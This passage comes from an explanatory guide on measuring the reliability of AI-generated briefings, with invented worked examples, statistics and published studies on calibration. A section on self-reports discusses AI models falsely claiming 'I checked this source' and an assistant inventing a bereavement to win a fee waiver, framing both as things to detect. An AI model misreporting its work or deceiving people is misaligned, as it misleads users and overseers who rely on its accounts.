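The remedy is to give each relation its own row, as in claims 3 and 5 of the table, and to put dated events on a timeline. Suppose bills in the 1,400 homes fell by a fifth, but energy prices also fell by a fifth that year. The rows for the homes and the bills would both pass. Only a row for the claim that the grant caused the fall would prompt the analyst to look for another explanation.

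### How fine the division should be

Splitting an answer into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson start from "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", divide it by state, and show that the splitting could continue down to "California exists". Checking small claims also takes time and money. Human checking in the FActScore study cost $4 per biography, with an average of 26 to 41 facts in each. SAFE takes 28 minutes and $0.49 per answer, according to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025).

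The extra work of splitting an answer doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change in GPT-4's verdicts when it judged claims in pieces, at two to four times the cost. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting considerably improved verdicts on numerical claims, but *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that it made them worse, mainly because some of the sub-questions concerned side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the point.

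Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. Splitting helped substantially when each claim came with its own matching evidence, but it didn't help and often did harm when the researchers repeated the evidence for the whole rumour beside every claim. A wrong verdict on one claim also damaged the final judgement more than leaving that claim undecided.

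These results apply to software that needs a single verdict. The analyst also splits the briefing to locate errors, which is useful even if her overall verdict stays the same. But the results suggest that she should divide a claim further only if the parts need different evidence, or if one part is decisive and another isn't. A study's author, year and title are all on the same catalogue page, so giving each its own row would add work without adding information. Checking the study's finding requires opening the study, so a decisive citation needs one row for whether the study exists and another for what it found.

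The size of a claim also changes the reliability figure. At 72% reliability, the analyst would expect 2.24 errors among the briefing's eight citations. If she divided each citation into author, year, title and finding, and each bad citation had one wrong part, she would expect the same 2.24 errors among 32 claims. Reliability would appear to rise from 72% to 93% without any change to the briefing. She therefore has to decide what counts as one claim before counting errors, and use the same definition whenever she compares briefings or models.

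## Measuring reliability for each kind of subtask

The reliability rates in the invented briefing, such as 98% for copied figures and 72% for citations, come from a reliability record. This is a table of the outputs someone has checked and the errors they found, with separate rows for each subtask and each model version.

### Building the record

The analyst lists every briefing that the current version of the model has written for her office and uses random numbers to pick from the list. If she picked from memory, she would probably choose too many briefings that people had complained about. She then samples claims within each subtask until she has 50 of each kind. If she drew 200 rated claims regardless of subtask, and all her briefings were like the invented one, she would get about 67 copied figures but only 33 calculations.

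The analyst has to define an error before she looks at any answers, because the definition can change the result greatly. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* tested a tool that extracts data from public health studies. Only 42% of its outputs were accurate, but 68% were acceptable, meaning usable in a real review. The analyst might count a copied figure as wrong if its digits, unit or year differ from the report, and treat a rounding slip as a minor error. For citations, a study that doesn't exist would be a major error and a misspelt author a minor one. She records severity in its own column so that she can later count major errors alone.

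The analyst also needs a rule for omissions. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested three models on studies used for a Japanese sepsis guideline. About 91% of the errors were missing or incorrect values, and the models seldom made a value up. She should therefore also compare the sampled briefings with her list of what a complete one must contain.

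Whoever finds the correct answers shouldn't see the model's first, because it is easy to accept a plausible figure. She can ask a colleague "When did the national scheme close?" instead of "Did it close in 2015?" For a calculation, the colleague gets the inputs and works out the total. For a citation, the colleague needs the author or title to look up the study, but can write down what it found before reading the briefing's version.

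The colleague will make mistakes too. When Oami and colleagues found faults in the human-extracted data during grading, they corrected the reference answers from the original publications. This is sensible, but it probably favours the model a little, because a disagreement with the model prompts a second look, while a mistake that the person and the model share goes unnoticed. The analyst can recheck a few random claims on which the two agreed.

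The finished record applies to one version of the model, used in one way. If the office switches versions or rewrites its standard instructions, she starts new rows. In the sepsis study, telling Gemini 1.5 Pro to review and improve its own answer raised the share of its outcome data that was free of errors from 28% to 63%, although both figures were very imprecise.

### How much 50 checks can show

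The invented record contains 50 checked claims for each subtask.

| Subtask (invented record) | Correct out of 50 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures copied from the supplied report | 49 | 98% | about 90% to nearly 100% |
| Recalled facts | 43 | 86% | 74% to 93% |
| Citations, with findings | 36 | 72% | 58% to 83% |
| Calculations | 48 | 96% | 87% to 99% |

Another 50 claims would give slightly different counts, and the intervals allow for this. If the analyst repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. They come from Wilson's formula:

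(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share correct, n is the number of checks and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For citations, p is 0.72 and n is 50, which gives 70.4% plus or minus 12.1 points. The simpler Wald formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when p is near 100%. It gives an interval from 94% to 102% for the copied figures and an interval of zero width for a perfect score.

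The analyst should expect between 1.4 and 3.3 errors among the briefing's eight citations, and between almost none and 1.3 among its 12 copied figures. Even copying figures, the most reliable subtask on record, could therefore produce one wrong figure per briefing.

To say that the model is better at one subtask than another, she needs an interval for the difference, which she can calculate from the two Wilson intervals.

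| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copied figures over citations | 26 | 12 to 40 |
| Calculations over citations | 24 | 10 to 38 |
| Recalled facts over citations | 14 | −2 to 29 |
| Copied figures over recalled facts | 12 | 1 to 24 |
| Calculations over recalled facts | 10 | −2 to 23 |
| Copied figures over calculations | 2 | −7 to 12 |

The data are clear evidence that citations are less reliable than copied figures and calculations. The gap between copied figures and recalled facts is borderline. Its interval only just excludes zero, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.06, and one borderline result among six comparisons isn't much evidence. The record also doesn't establish that recalled facts are more reliable than citations. If the true gap is 14 points, she would need about 130 checks of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

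Her plan to check recalled facts and citations first still makes sense despite this uncertainty. Together, 79 out of 100 were correct, compared with 97 out of 100 copied figures and calculations, and the intervals (70–86% and 92–99%) don't overlap. But she can't tell whether recalled facts or citations are less reliable.

All of this assumes that the 50 checks are independent. Suppose instead that the citations came from ten briefings, five from each, and that a briefing with one bad citation tends to have others, with a correlation of 0.2. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8. The 50 checks are then equivalent to about 28 independent ones, and the interval for citations widens to 54–85%. Taking only one or two claims from each of many briefings avoids most of this problem.

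### Partial pooling when counts are small

Fifty checks per subtask may be manageable with four subtasks, but not if the analyst also wants separate rates for citations in housing, energy and medicine. Suppose she has checked only five medical citations and found two correct. A 40% rate from five checks is nearly useless on its own, but using the overall citation rate of 72% instead would ignore the three errors she found.

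Partial pooling combines the two. It uses the same tally of real and imagined answers as the Beta-Binomial model:

estimate = (correct answers + μ × ν) ÷ (checks + ν)

Here μ is the rate for related subtasks, and ν is the number of imagined answers that rate counts as. If μ is 72% and ν is 20, the estimate for medical citations is (2 + 14.4) ÷ 25, or 66%. If she goes on to check 50 and finds 20 correct, the estimate falls to 49%, because the real checks now outnumber the imagined ones.

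The right value of ν depends on how similar the subtasks are, which we can partly estimate from the record. The four rates in the invented record range from 72% to 98%, a far wider spread than chance would produce if the subtasks were equally reliable. A rough fit gives a ν of about 8, so pooling all four towards their 88% average would raise the citation rate only from 72% to 74%. Setting ν at 200 would raise it to 85% and hide the problem with citations. Pooling, like the carry-over in people's beliefs, goes wrong when it assumes that tasks are more closely related than they are.

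*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents HIP-LLM, a fuller model that includes partial pooling. HIP-LLM divides a language model's work into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as coding in Python. Subdomains within a domain share μ and ν, so a result in one changes the estimate for the others, but separate domains share neither. The researchers separate coding from law because the two draw on different skills, though complete independence is a strong assumption if some models are better at almost everything.

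HIP-LLM then averages the subdomain rates, weighting each by how often that kind of task comes up in real use. Engineers call this mix of tasks the operational profile. An office can estimate it by sorting its logged requests into types and counting them. The mix of rated claims in the briefing is a small operational profile.

"Imprecise" in the name refers to the prior belief. An analyst may not know whether μ is nearer 65% or 80%, or whether ν should be 5 or 50, so any single choice would look more certain than it is. If she tries the whole range with two correct out of five, her estimates for medical citations run from 53% to 76%, and she can report that range instead of 66%. HIP-LLM does this one level higher, treating μ and ν as uncertain and letting the assumptions about them vary within ranges.

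HIP-LLM also defines reliability as the chance of getting the next n tasks all correct, which is useful when every figure in a set must be right. If the rate for copied figures were exactly 98%, the chance that all 12 in a briefing were right would be 0.98¹², or 78%. But the analyst's 98% is an estimate from only 50 checks. If she considered every rate equally likely before checking, that adds one right and one wrong answer to her tally, making it 50 right out of 52. The chance that the first figure is right is then 50/52. If it is right, the chance for the second is 51/53, and so on up to 61/63 for the twelfth. Multiplying these gives a 65% chance that all 12 are right.

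That calculation and HIP-LLM both require independent tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues intend HIP-LLM for tasks that each start in a new chat, and warn that it doesn't suit long chains of tasks in which one result feeds into the next. They also assume that someone can grade every answer correctly.

The HIP-LLM simulations don't show that the method's added complexity makes estimates more accurate. The true overall reliability was 58.6%, and the smaller samples had between 100 and 1,000 checks per subdomain. With the correct operational profile, a simple model without pooling gave 57.8%, an earlier pooling model called HiBayES gave 57.5%, and HIP-LLM gave a range from 57.4% to 58.2%. None of the simulations tested samples with as few as five checks, where pooling should help most. An office with 50 checks per subtask could reasonably keep separate counts, weight them by its own mix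 of tasks, and use pooling only for subtasks with hardly any data.

### Profiles that don't repeat

Readers may treat a table of rates by subtask as a profile of a model's stable strengths and weaknesses. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether one kind of profile stayed the same on different questions. The study gave 33 models 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, with 250 in each of six domains. For each question, the models gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

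For each domain, Cacioli calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model whose confidence carried no information would score 50%. The score measures neither accuracy nor calibration, so a model could be right 95% of the time and still score 50% if it were just as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones.

Cacioli then split the questions randomly into two halves and compared each model's six-domain profile in one half with its profile in the other. A correlation of 1 would mean the profile had the same shape in both. The median correlation was 0.16, and a larger set of random splits gave 0.08. The models' overall scores were much more consistent between halves, with a correlation of 0.87. The average for each domain across all 33 models was also fairly stable. Confidence separated right from wrong answers best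 on applied professional questions, at 75%, and worst on formal reasoning and natural science, at about 66%.

Individual profiles were unstable largely because good models make few mistakes. Half of the 198 model-domain combinations had 20 errors or fewer, and 28 had fewer than ten. A few contrasts within a single model may still be real. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89% on applied questions and 49% on natural science, and the intervals for the two scores were far apart. However, its run covered only 981 questions, and Cacioli singled out this spread because it was the widest of all.

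The study's first version also reported a strange profile for GPT-oss-120B, caused by a software fault. The model had given no confidence figure for 980 of the 1,500 questions, and the program reading its replies had filled in 50 each time. With those values included, the model's confidence seemed to separate right from wrong answers only 53% of the time. On its 518 usable answers, the score was 80%. Cacioli withdrew the claim and says the fault was found because the raw replies and code had been released.

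Small differences between domains for a single model in a table like this are therefore too unreliable to plan checking around. The 0.16 doesn't apply directly to accuracy, which is easier to estimate because it uses every checked answer and doesn't depend on a comparison with a handful of errors. But the invented record is also unreliable where errors are rare. Copied figures rank above calculations only because they had one error and calculations had two, and another sample could easily reverse that order. The analyst can test her ranking by splitting each set of 50 into two random halves and comparing the resulting rankings. If she can't check a claim, she should leave the cell blank rather than enter a default.

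The domain labels were a weak guide too. Across models, the average correlation between scores on two subjects was 0.17, whether or not the subjects were in the same domain. Medical citations and housing citations also share a label, so she should check that their error rates are similar before pooling them.

Larger projects also have too little evidence for some estimates. *SciLitBench* (2026) tests literature-review work, including extracting data from 888 papers. It classes 69 of its 88 estimates for particular models and fields as supported, nine as unstable and ten as unsupported.

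### Accuracy by subtask in real jobs

Systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question, provide some of the best evidence from real work. Reviewers extract the same details from every study, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy on different subtasks within one job.

In their sepsis study, Oami and colleagues had three models from 2024 (ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) extract data from 36 papers, three times each. Each session covered 504 items of background information, such as study design, and 208 items on outcomes, such as deaths. The models passed on 82% to 92% of the background items but only 28% to 81% of the outcome items. Some of that gap comes from the grading, because a background item passed if about 80% of its information was correct, whereas an outcome item passed only if its numbers had no errors.

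In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) used newer models to extract data from eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young people. Both models were fully correct on all 32 study characteristics (author, year, journal and design) and on 96 of 112 outcomes, but on only 44 of 64 details of the repeat operation. The 95% Wilson intervals are 89–100% for the study characteristics and 57–79% for the operation details. That gap is large enough to take seriously, even though both intervals are too narrow, because the fields come from the same eight papers, and the resident who graded the answers wasn't blinded.

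The paper's headline figure doesn't match its more detailed counts. The paper says at least one model was fully correct in 365 of 384 fields, or 95%. But its counts for the six types of data add up to 339, or 88%, and so do its totals for each combination of right and wrong answers. A reader can find the mistake only because the paper reports the parts separately.

A third review found almost the opposite order. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, tested a commercial review platform on studies of the economic burden of pancreatic cancer. The platform did worst on study characteristics and best on patients' use of healthcare.

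| Study | Details about the study | Numerical results |
|---|---|---|
| Oami and colleagues | 82–92% | 28–81% |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues (both models correct) | 100% | 86% |
| Wang-Silvanto and colleagues | 63% | 84% for healthcare use, 66% for costs |

The models, instructions and grading rules all differed, so it is hard to say why the order changed. The same label may also cover different work, from finding a paper's author and year, which is trivial, to classifying its design, which can take judgement. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 100% on identifying whether a paper's authors had stated the purpose of their model, and 32% on classifying the authors' disciplines in detail. Both tasks could be labelled "study details", so a subtask needs a description narrow enough that two people would assign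 the same claims to it.

News answers show a different split. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%, and 45% had at least one significant problem. These percentages are shares of whole answers, so they can't be used as error rates for individual claims.

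The sourcing average mostly reflects one assistant. The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with under 25% for each of the others. If the four supplied equal numbers of answers, the other three must have averaged about 17%. A user of one of those three who relied on the 31% average would overestimate sourcing problems, and a Gemini user would badly underestimate them. The assistants have changed since 2025, so these figures are out of date, but there is still reason to keep a separate row for each model.

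A smaller test measured separately whether chatbots' links led to articles and whether those articles matched what the chatbots wrote. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes how Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor, asked seven chatbots every day for a month for Québec's main news, with a link for each story. Of 839 links, 311 (37%) led to an actual article, and 142 of those articles (46%) matched what the chatbot had written about them. Checking only whether the links worked would have missed the mismatches.

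### When benchmark scores transfer

A published score is a good guide to one's own work if the test used similar tasks in similar proportions, and the same model version, setup and definition of an error. Few published scores meet all these conditions, but a difference in proportions is the easiest to correct, because anyone with separate scores for each subtask can reweight them to match their own work.

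Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate this with two reading tests. In their table, GPT-4o scores 91% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55% on RACE-H, a set of school comprehension questions. A user whose work was 90% like BoolQ and 10% like RACE-H would see about 87% accuracy, while a user with the reverse mix would see about 59%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the mix would hardly matter (89% or 85%). Elsewhere the paper ranks GPT-4o second of four models on RACE-H, above two that score over 80% in the table, so the 55% may be a mistake. The same calculation would work with a corrected score.

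Reweighting can't fix differences within a subtask. Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, developed a data-extraction system on 290 trials of therapy for insomnia, where GPT-4o was 73% accurate. On ten psoriasis trials from another team's study, the same model was 84% accurate. Its accuracy rose to 96% when the researchers had it extract a few items at a time instead of all at once. Accuracy would probably be lower on new material, because they made this change to fix omissions they had seen in those same ten trials.

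Models may do well on published tests because they saw the material in training. Oami and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' accuracy on open-access papers with their accuracy on paywalled ones, which the models are less likely to have seen. The models were not consistently more accurate on the open papers. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, got 79% of outcomes right in open papers and 84% in paywalled ones. With 36 papers, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

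A benchmark is most useful before an office has any checks of its own. The analyst can use the score as a prior belief, weighted as if it came from a few answers she had checked, and her own results will outweigh it as they accumulate. If a published test scored the model at 90% on citations and she counted that as ten answers, nine of them correct, her estimate would start at 90%. After the 50 checks in the invented record, which found 36 correct citations, it would be (36 + 9) ÷ 60, or 75%.

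## What the model's own statements of confidence are worth

Based on the invented reliability record, the analyst can expect about two errors among the briefing's eight citations. She can't tell which ones are wrong, because all eight have the same 72% reliability rate. A signal that varied between citations would help her choose which to check. She can get four such signals from the model itself: stated confidence, hedging words, token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers.

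### Four signals and how to obtain them

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ended each multiple-choice question by asking for a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 100 meant certainty and 25 meant a random guess among four options. This works with any model, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and the researchers warn that it may partly reflect the wording of the request. Models also round their figures. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that six ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies on one set of questions, so small differences between figures may mean little.

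Hedging words such as "probably" come with the answer, but readers attach different probabilities to the same word. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well nine models could put probabilities into words. The models saw 100 numbers from a simulated forecast and picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They picked another phrase for how firm the forecast was, since a forecast of 85% is firmer if it draws on 950 cases than on 50. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for firmness, or 0.57 under a different scoring rule. For firmness, all nine models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". The models were describing numbers they were given, so the test doesn't show whether their hedges match their own accuracy, but it suggests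 that "somewhat uncertain" in an answer may carry very little information.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the answer is a single letter, a researcher can read off that letter's probability. Michael and colleagues rescaled these probabilities so that the permitted letters added up to 100%. If B had 60%, the other permitted letters 15% in total and all other tokens 25%, the confidence in B would be 60 ÷ 75, or 80%. For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, token probabilities were about as well calibrated as the confidence the models stated, or slightly worse, and tended to be higher.

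This method fails when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Once it has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to come next, however weak the reasoning was. The method is also hard to apply to a sentence in a briefing, because the probability of the words depends on how many other ways the same fact could be phrased. Many companies also don't give users these probabilities.

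To measure agreement, the analyst asks the same question in several new chats, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. She might ask "What did Harlow and Pike find about heating bills?" five times and compare the answers. A model that is guessing will often give different answers. But wrong answers can also agree, because the model picked up a common error in training or misread the question in the same way every time. In the hedging test, GPT-5.4 chose identical phrases on every repetition, including for firmness, where its choices were poor.

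Suppose, in another invented example, that she does this for 100 citations, of which 72 are correct. All five answers agree for 65 of the correct citations and 8 of the wrong ones. A citation with full agreement is then correct 65 times out of 73, or 89%, and one without it is correct 7 times out of 27, or 26%. Repetition has separated correct citations from wrong ones well, but eight wrong ones still had full agreement, and asking 50 times wouldn't expose an error that the model makes every time. A different model might expose it, if that model doesn't make the same error.

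### Calibration and ranking

A confidence signal can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. In the table, two invented models each answer ten questions and get seven right.

| | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Average confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
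| Model B | 99% | 90% | 96% | 0.24 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help a user choose which answers to check. A user who checked Model B's three least confident answers would find all of its errors, even though the model is badly overconfident.

The Brier score, a common way to grade confidence figures, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Model A has the better Brier score even though Model B is more useful to someone deciding what to check first. The score combines calibration and ranking, so a user who sees only the total can't tell which of the two a model is bad at.

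Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. Someone who has checked enough of Model B's answers can learn to treat 90% as a warning. Because Model A's figures are identical, no correction can make them separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Opposite errors that cancel out

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of 100 unit conversions and 100 dates, and gets 95 of the conversions and 65 of the dates right. It is right 160 times out of 200, so its stated confidence matches its overall accuracy. But it is underconfident by 15 points on conversions and overconfident by 15 points on dates. A user who relied on the 80% figure would expect 20 wrong dates and get 35.

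The perfect average also depends on the mix of questions. With 150 conversions and 50 dates, the model would be right 87.5% of the time and would look underconfident. Raising all its stated confidences to correct this would make those for dates even worse.

Separating the two subtasks exposes the problem only if someone knows where to split them. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for groups of miscalibrated answers without naming the groups in advance. For each answer, they subtracted the confidence from the outcome, so overconfidence tends to give negative differences. They then trained software to place questions with similar differences close together, and averaged the differences among neighbours. On artificial data with three hidden groups, confidence looked nearly calibrated overall, but the method's estimates correlated at 0.95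 with the true errors.

They then tried the method on twelve models and four sets of questions, for 48 combinations. In 18 of these, the calibration error in the worst region was at least six points higher than the overall error, and that region contained 41% of the test questions on average. The gap was smaller in the other 30, and some models were overconfident throughout. In several model families, calibration was more uneven in the larger models. Standard corrections, which adjust a confidence figure regardless of question type, improved average calibration but often made accurate figures less accurate.

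These were base models, which haven't had the training that turns a model into an assistant, so the numbers don't apply directly to a chatbot. One of the four sets had no factual answers. Its "correct" answer was whichever of two replies a person had preferred, and the confidence was the model's predicted probability of that preference. The method also needs a lot of data. Each artificial set had 10,000 examples, whereas an analyst with 50 checks per subtask can test only the groups she thinks of herself.

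Multicalibration requires confidence figures to be calibrated within every one of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. A date in a medical answer belongs to both "dates" and "medicine". *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Software finds the group and confidence level where the figure is furthest from the actual share of right answers, giving more weight to larger groups, and replaces the figure with that share. It repeats this until every group's error is within a set limit. In the example of conversions and dates, this takes two corrections, which change 80% to 95% for conversions and to 65% for dates.

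Confidence scores calibrated by topic can still be too high for some answers and too low for others. Fedorova and colleagues calibrated scores this way, then examined answers to computer-security questions from Qwen3-8B, a small model. Among answers with scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest, even though the average score was about 76% in both groups.

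The researchers chose that case to illustrate the problem, and the overall gains were smaller. Across four sets of questions, grouping by reasoning as well as topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with grouping by topic alone. Still, a user who can see a model's reasoning can easily use it to decide what to check first. If two citations have the same confidence figure, it makes sense to start with the one where the reasoning went back and forth between alternatives.

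### Hard questions, easy questions and newer models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam and mostly underconfident on science trivia, which was easy for them.

Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person is known to have reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real chance. For the one-year range, stated confidence averaged 34.2% when the real chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, it averaged 80.5% when the real chance was 92.0%. The real chance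 rose by 82 percentage points between these two ranges, while stated confidence rose by only 46. People show the same pattern, and noise in their confidence may be enough to produce it.

Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On LifeEval, their confidence matched their scores much more closely than the chat models' did. The reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and scored 54.2%, while the six chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%. However, the width of the range in a LifeEval question makes its difficulty obvious. A request for a citation has no such sign of how hard it will be for the model, so stated confidence may follow difficulty less closely in a real briefing.

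ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested slightly newer models. Their 200 private questions, 50 of each kind, covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts the model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

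| | Brier score | Share right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 12.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 14.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 6.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 8.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 34.4 points |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 5.3 points |

To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence. They then averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each band, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

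Newer models mostly had better Brier scores, but not always because their calibration had improved. Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than Opus 4.1 and was right more often, but its calibration error was slightly higher. From Opus 4.5 to 4.6, accuracy barely changed and the calibration error halved. The clear exception was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models tested. It was overconfident on spatial questions and exact words but slightly underconfident on the unknowable facts.

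Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. This is a harsh comparison because the guesser is usually wrong but scores well by stating low confidence. A model that is right 67% of the time and states 67% for every answer would score 0.22. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, scored better than that, so its stated confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the roughly 0.25 it would have scored by stating 55% every time.

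The newest models in this test date from early 2026, and companies have since released several more generations. The questions also gave the models four possible answers, which a briefing doesn't.

### Reports such as "I checked this source"

A model may also describe its own work, for instance by writing "I checked this source" beside a citation. The analyst can treat that sentence as another claim with its own row. Many assistants show a log of the searches they ran and the pages they opened, which is much better evidence. If the study isn't in the log, the model didn't open it, but even if it is, the model may have read only the abstract or misunderstood the finding.

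Without a log, the value of the phrase "I checked this source" depends on how much more often it appears beside correct citations than wrong ones. Suppose 72% of citations are correct, and the model writes the phrase beside 60% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. A citation with the phrase is then correct 76% of the time, barely above the 72% for all citations. If the phrase appeared beside only 10% of the wrong ones, the figure would be 94%. The analyst can estimate how often the phrase appears beside correct and wrong citations from those she has already checked.

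Models can also be poor judges of finished answers. In one of the sets used by Michael and colleagues, the models stated how confident they were in answers prepared by someone else. About half of those answers were deliberately false, and on average the models were too confident that the answers were right. A model that really has reread its citations may therefore still approve bad ones.

OpenAI's rules require its models to be honest about failed work. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a user asks ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family, and must admit that it failed.

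Published error rates are a poor substitute for checking a model's reports of what it did. OpenAI's hallucination benchmark for GPT-6 Astra covers only claims about the model's abilities, and those can be accurate even when its account of what it did in a particular chat is false. The October 2026 addendum to the system card for GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI's technical report on the model) includes six measures of factual error. These may miss a false claim such as "I checked this source," because the citation itself can be accurate.

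### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. One of its standards of honesty is calibration, which the essay *Model Integrity and Character* quotes as having "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning".

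OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The April 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Under the new version, models should be transparent about what they know and don't know, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI said that current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

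These documents describe what the companies want, so the analyst can't get an error rate from them. Other parts of training may even work against those aims. Michael and colleagues suggest that training on people's ratings could make models express more confidence, if people prefer answers that sound sure.

### Correcting the figures before using them

The analyst can find out how far to trust the model's confidence figures in her own work by adding them to the reliability record. She asks the model for a figure for each claim, using the same wording every time, and records it before anyone checks the claim. Suppose the 50 citations in the invented record divide as follows.

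| Stated confidence in a citation (invented) | Checked | Correct | Corrected confidence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 30 | 25 | 83% | 66% to 93% |
| Below 90% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 34% to 74% |

From then on, she treats any confidence figure of 90% or more on a citation as 83%, and any lower figure as 55%. Readers may misjudge even accurate figures, but these two are based on results from her own office. She uses only two bands because 50 checks are too few for more.

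She needs a separate correction for each of the other subtasks, because the same stated confidence can correspond to a different accuracy in each. The record has only two errors in 50 calculations, so she can't yet tell whether the model's confidence is higher for right totals than for wrong ones.

Like the rest of the record, the corrections apply to only one version of the model, and a new version may keep the old name. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026, three weeks after making it the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the updated model made more factual errors than the earlier version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. A confidence figure that was accurate in mid-October might have been too high by November.

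The analyst should first use the corrected figures to decide the order of her checks. Suppose the model states 90% confidence or more for five of the briefing's eight citations and less for the other three. If she has time for three checks, checking those three less confident citations will find about 1.4 errors on average, compared with 0.8 if she picks at random. If the difference in accuracy between the two groups is due to chance, she will still find as many errors on average as she would by picking at random.

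Skipping checks because the model gave a high confidence figure is riskier. If she accepted the five citations with higher confidence unchecked, she would let through about 0.8 errors on average, or 1.7 if their true accuracy is at the bottom of its interval. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such citations are wrong, she would have to check 59 in a row without finding an error, but five of her first 30 were wrong.

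## Choosing what to accept, check or discard

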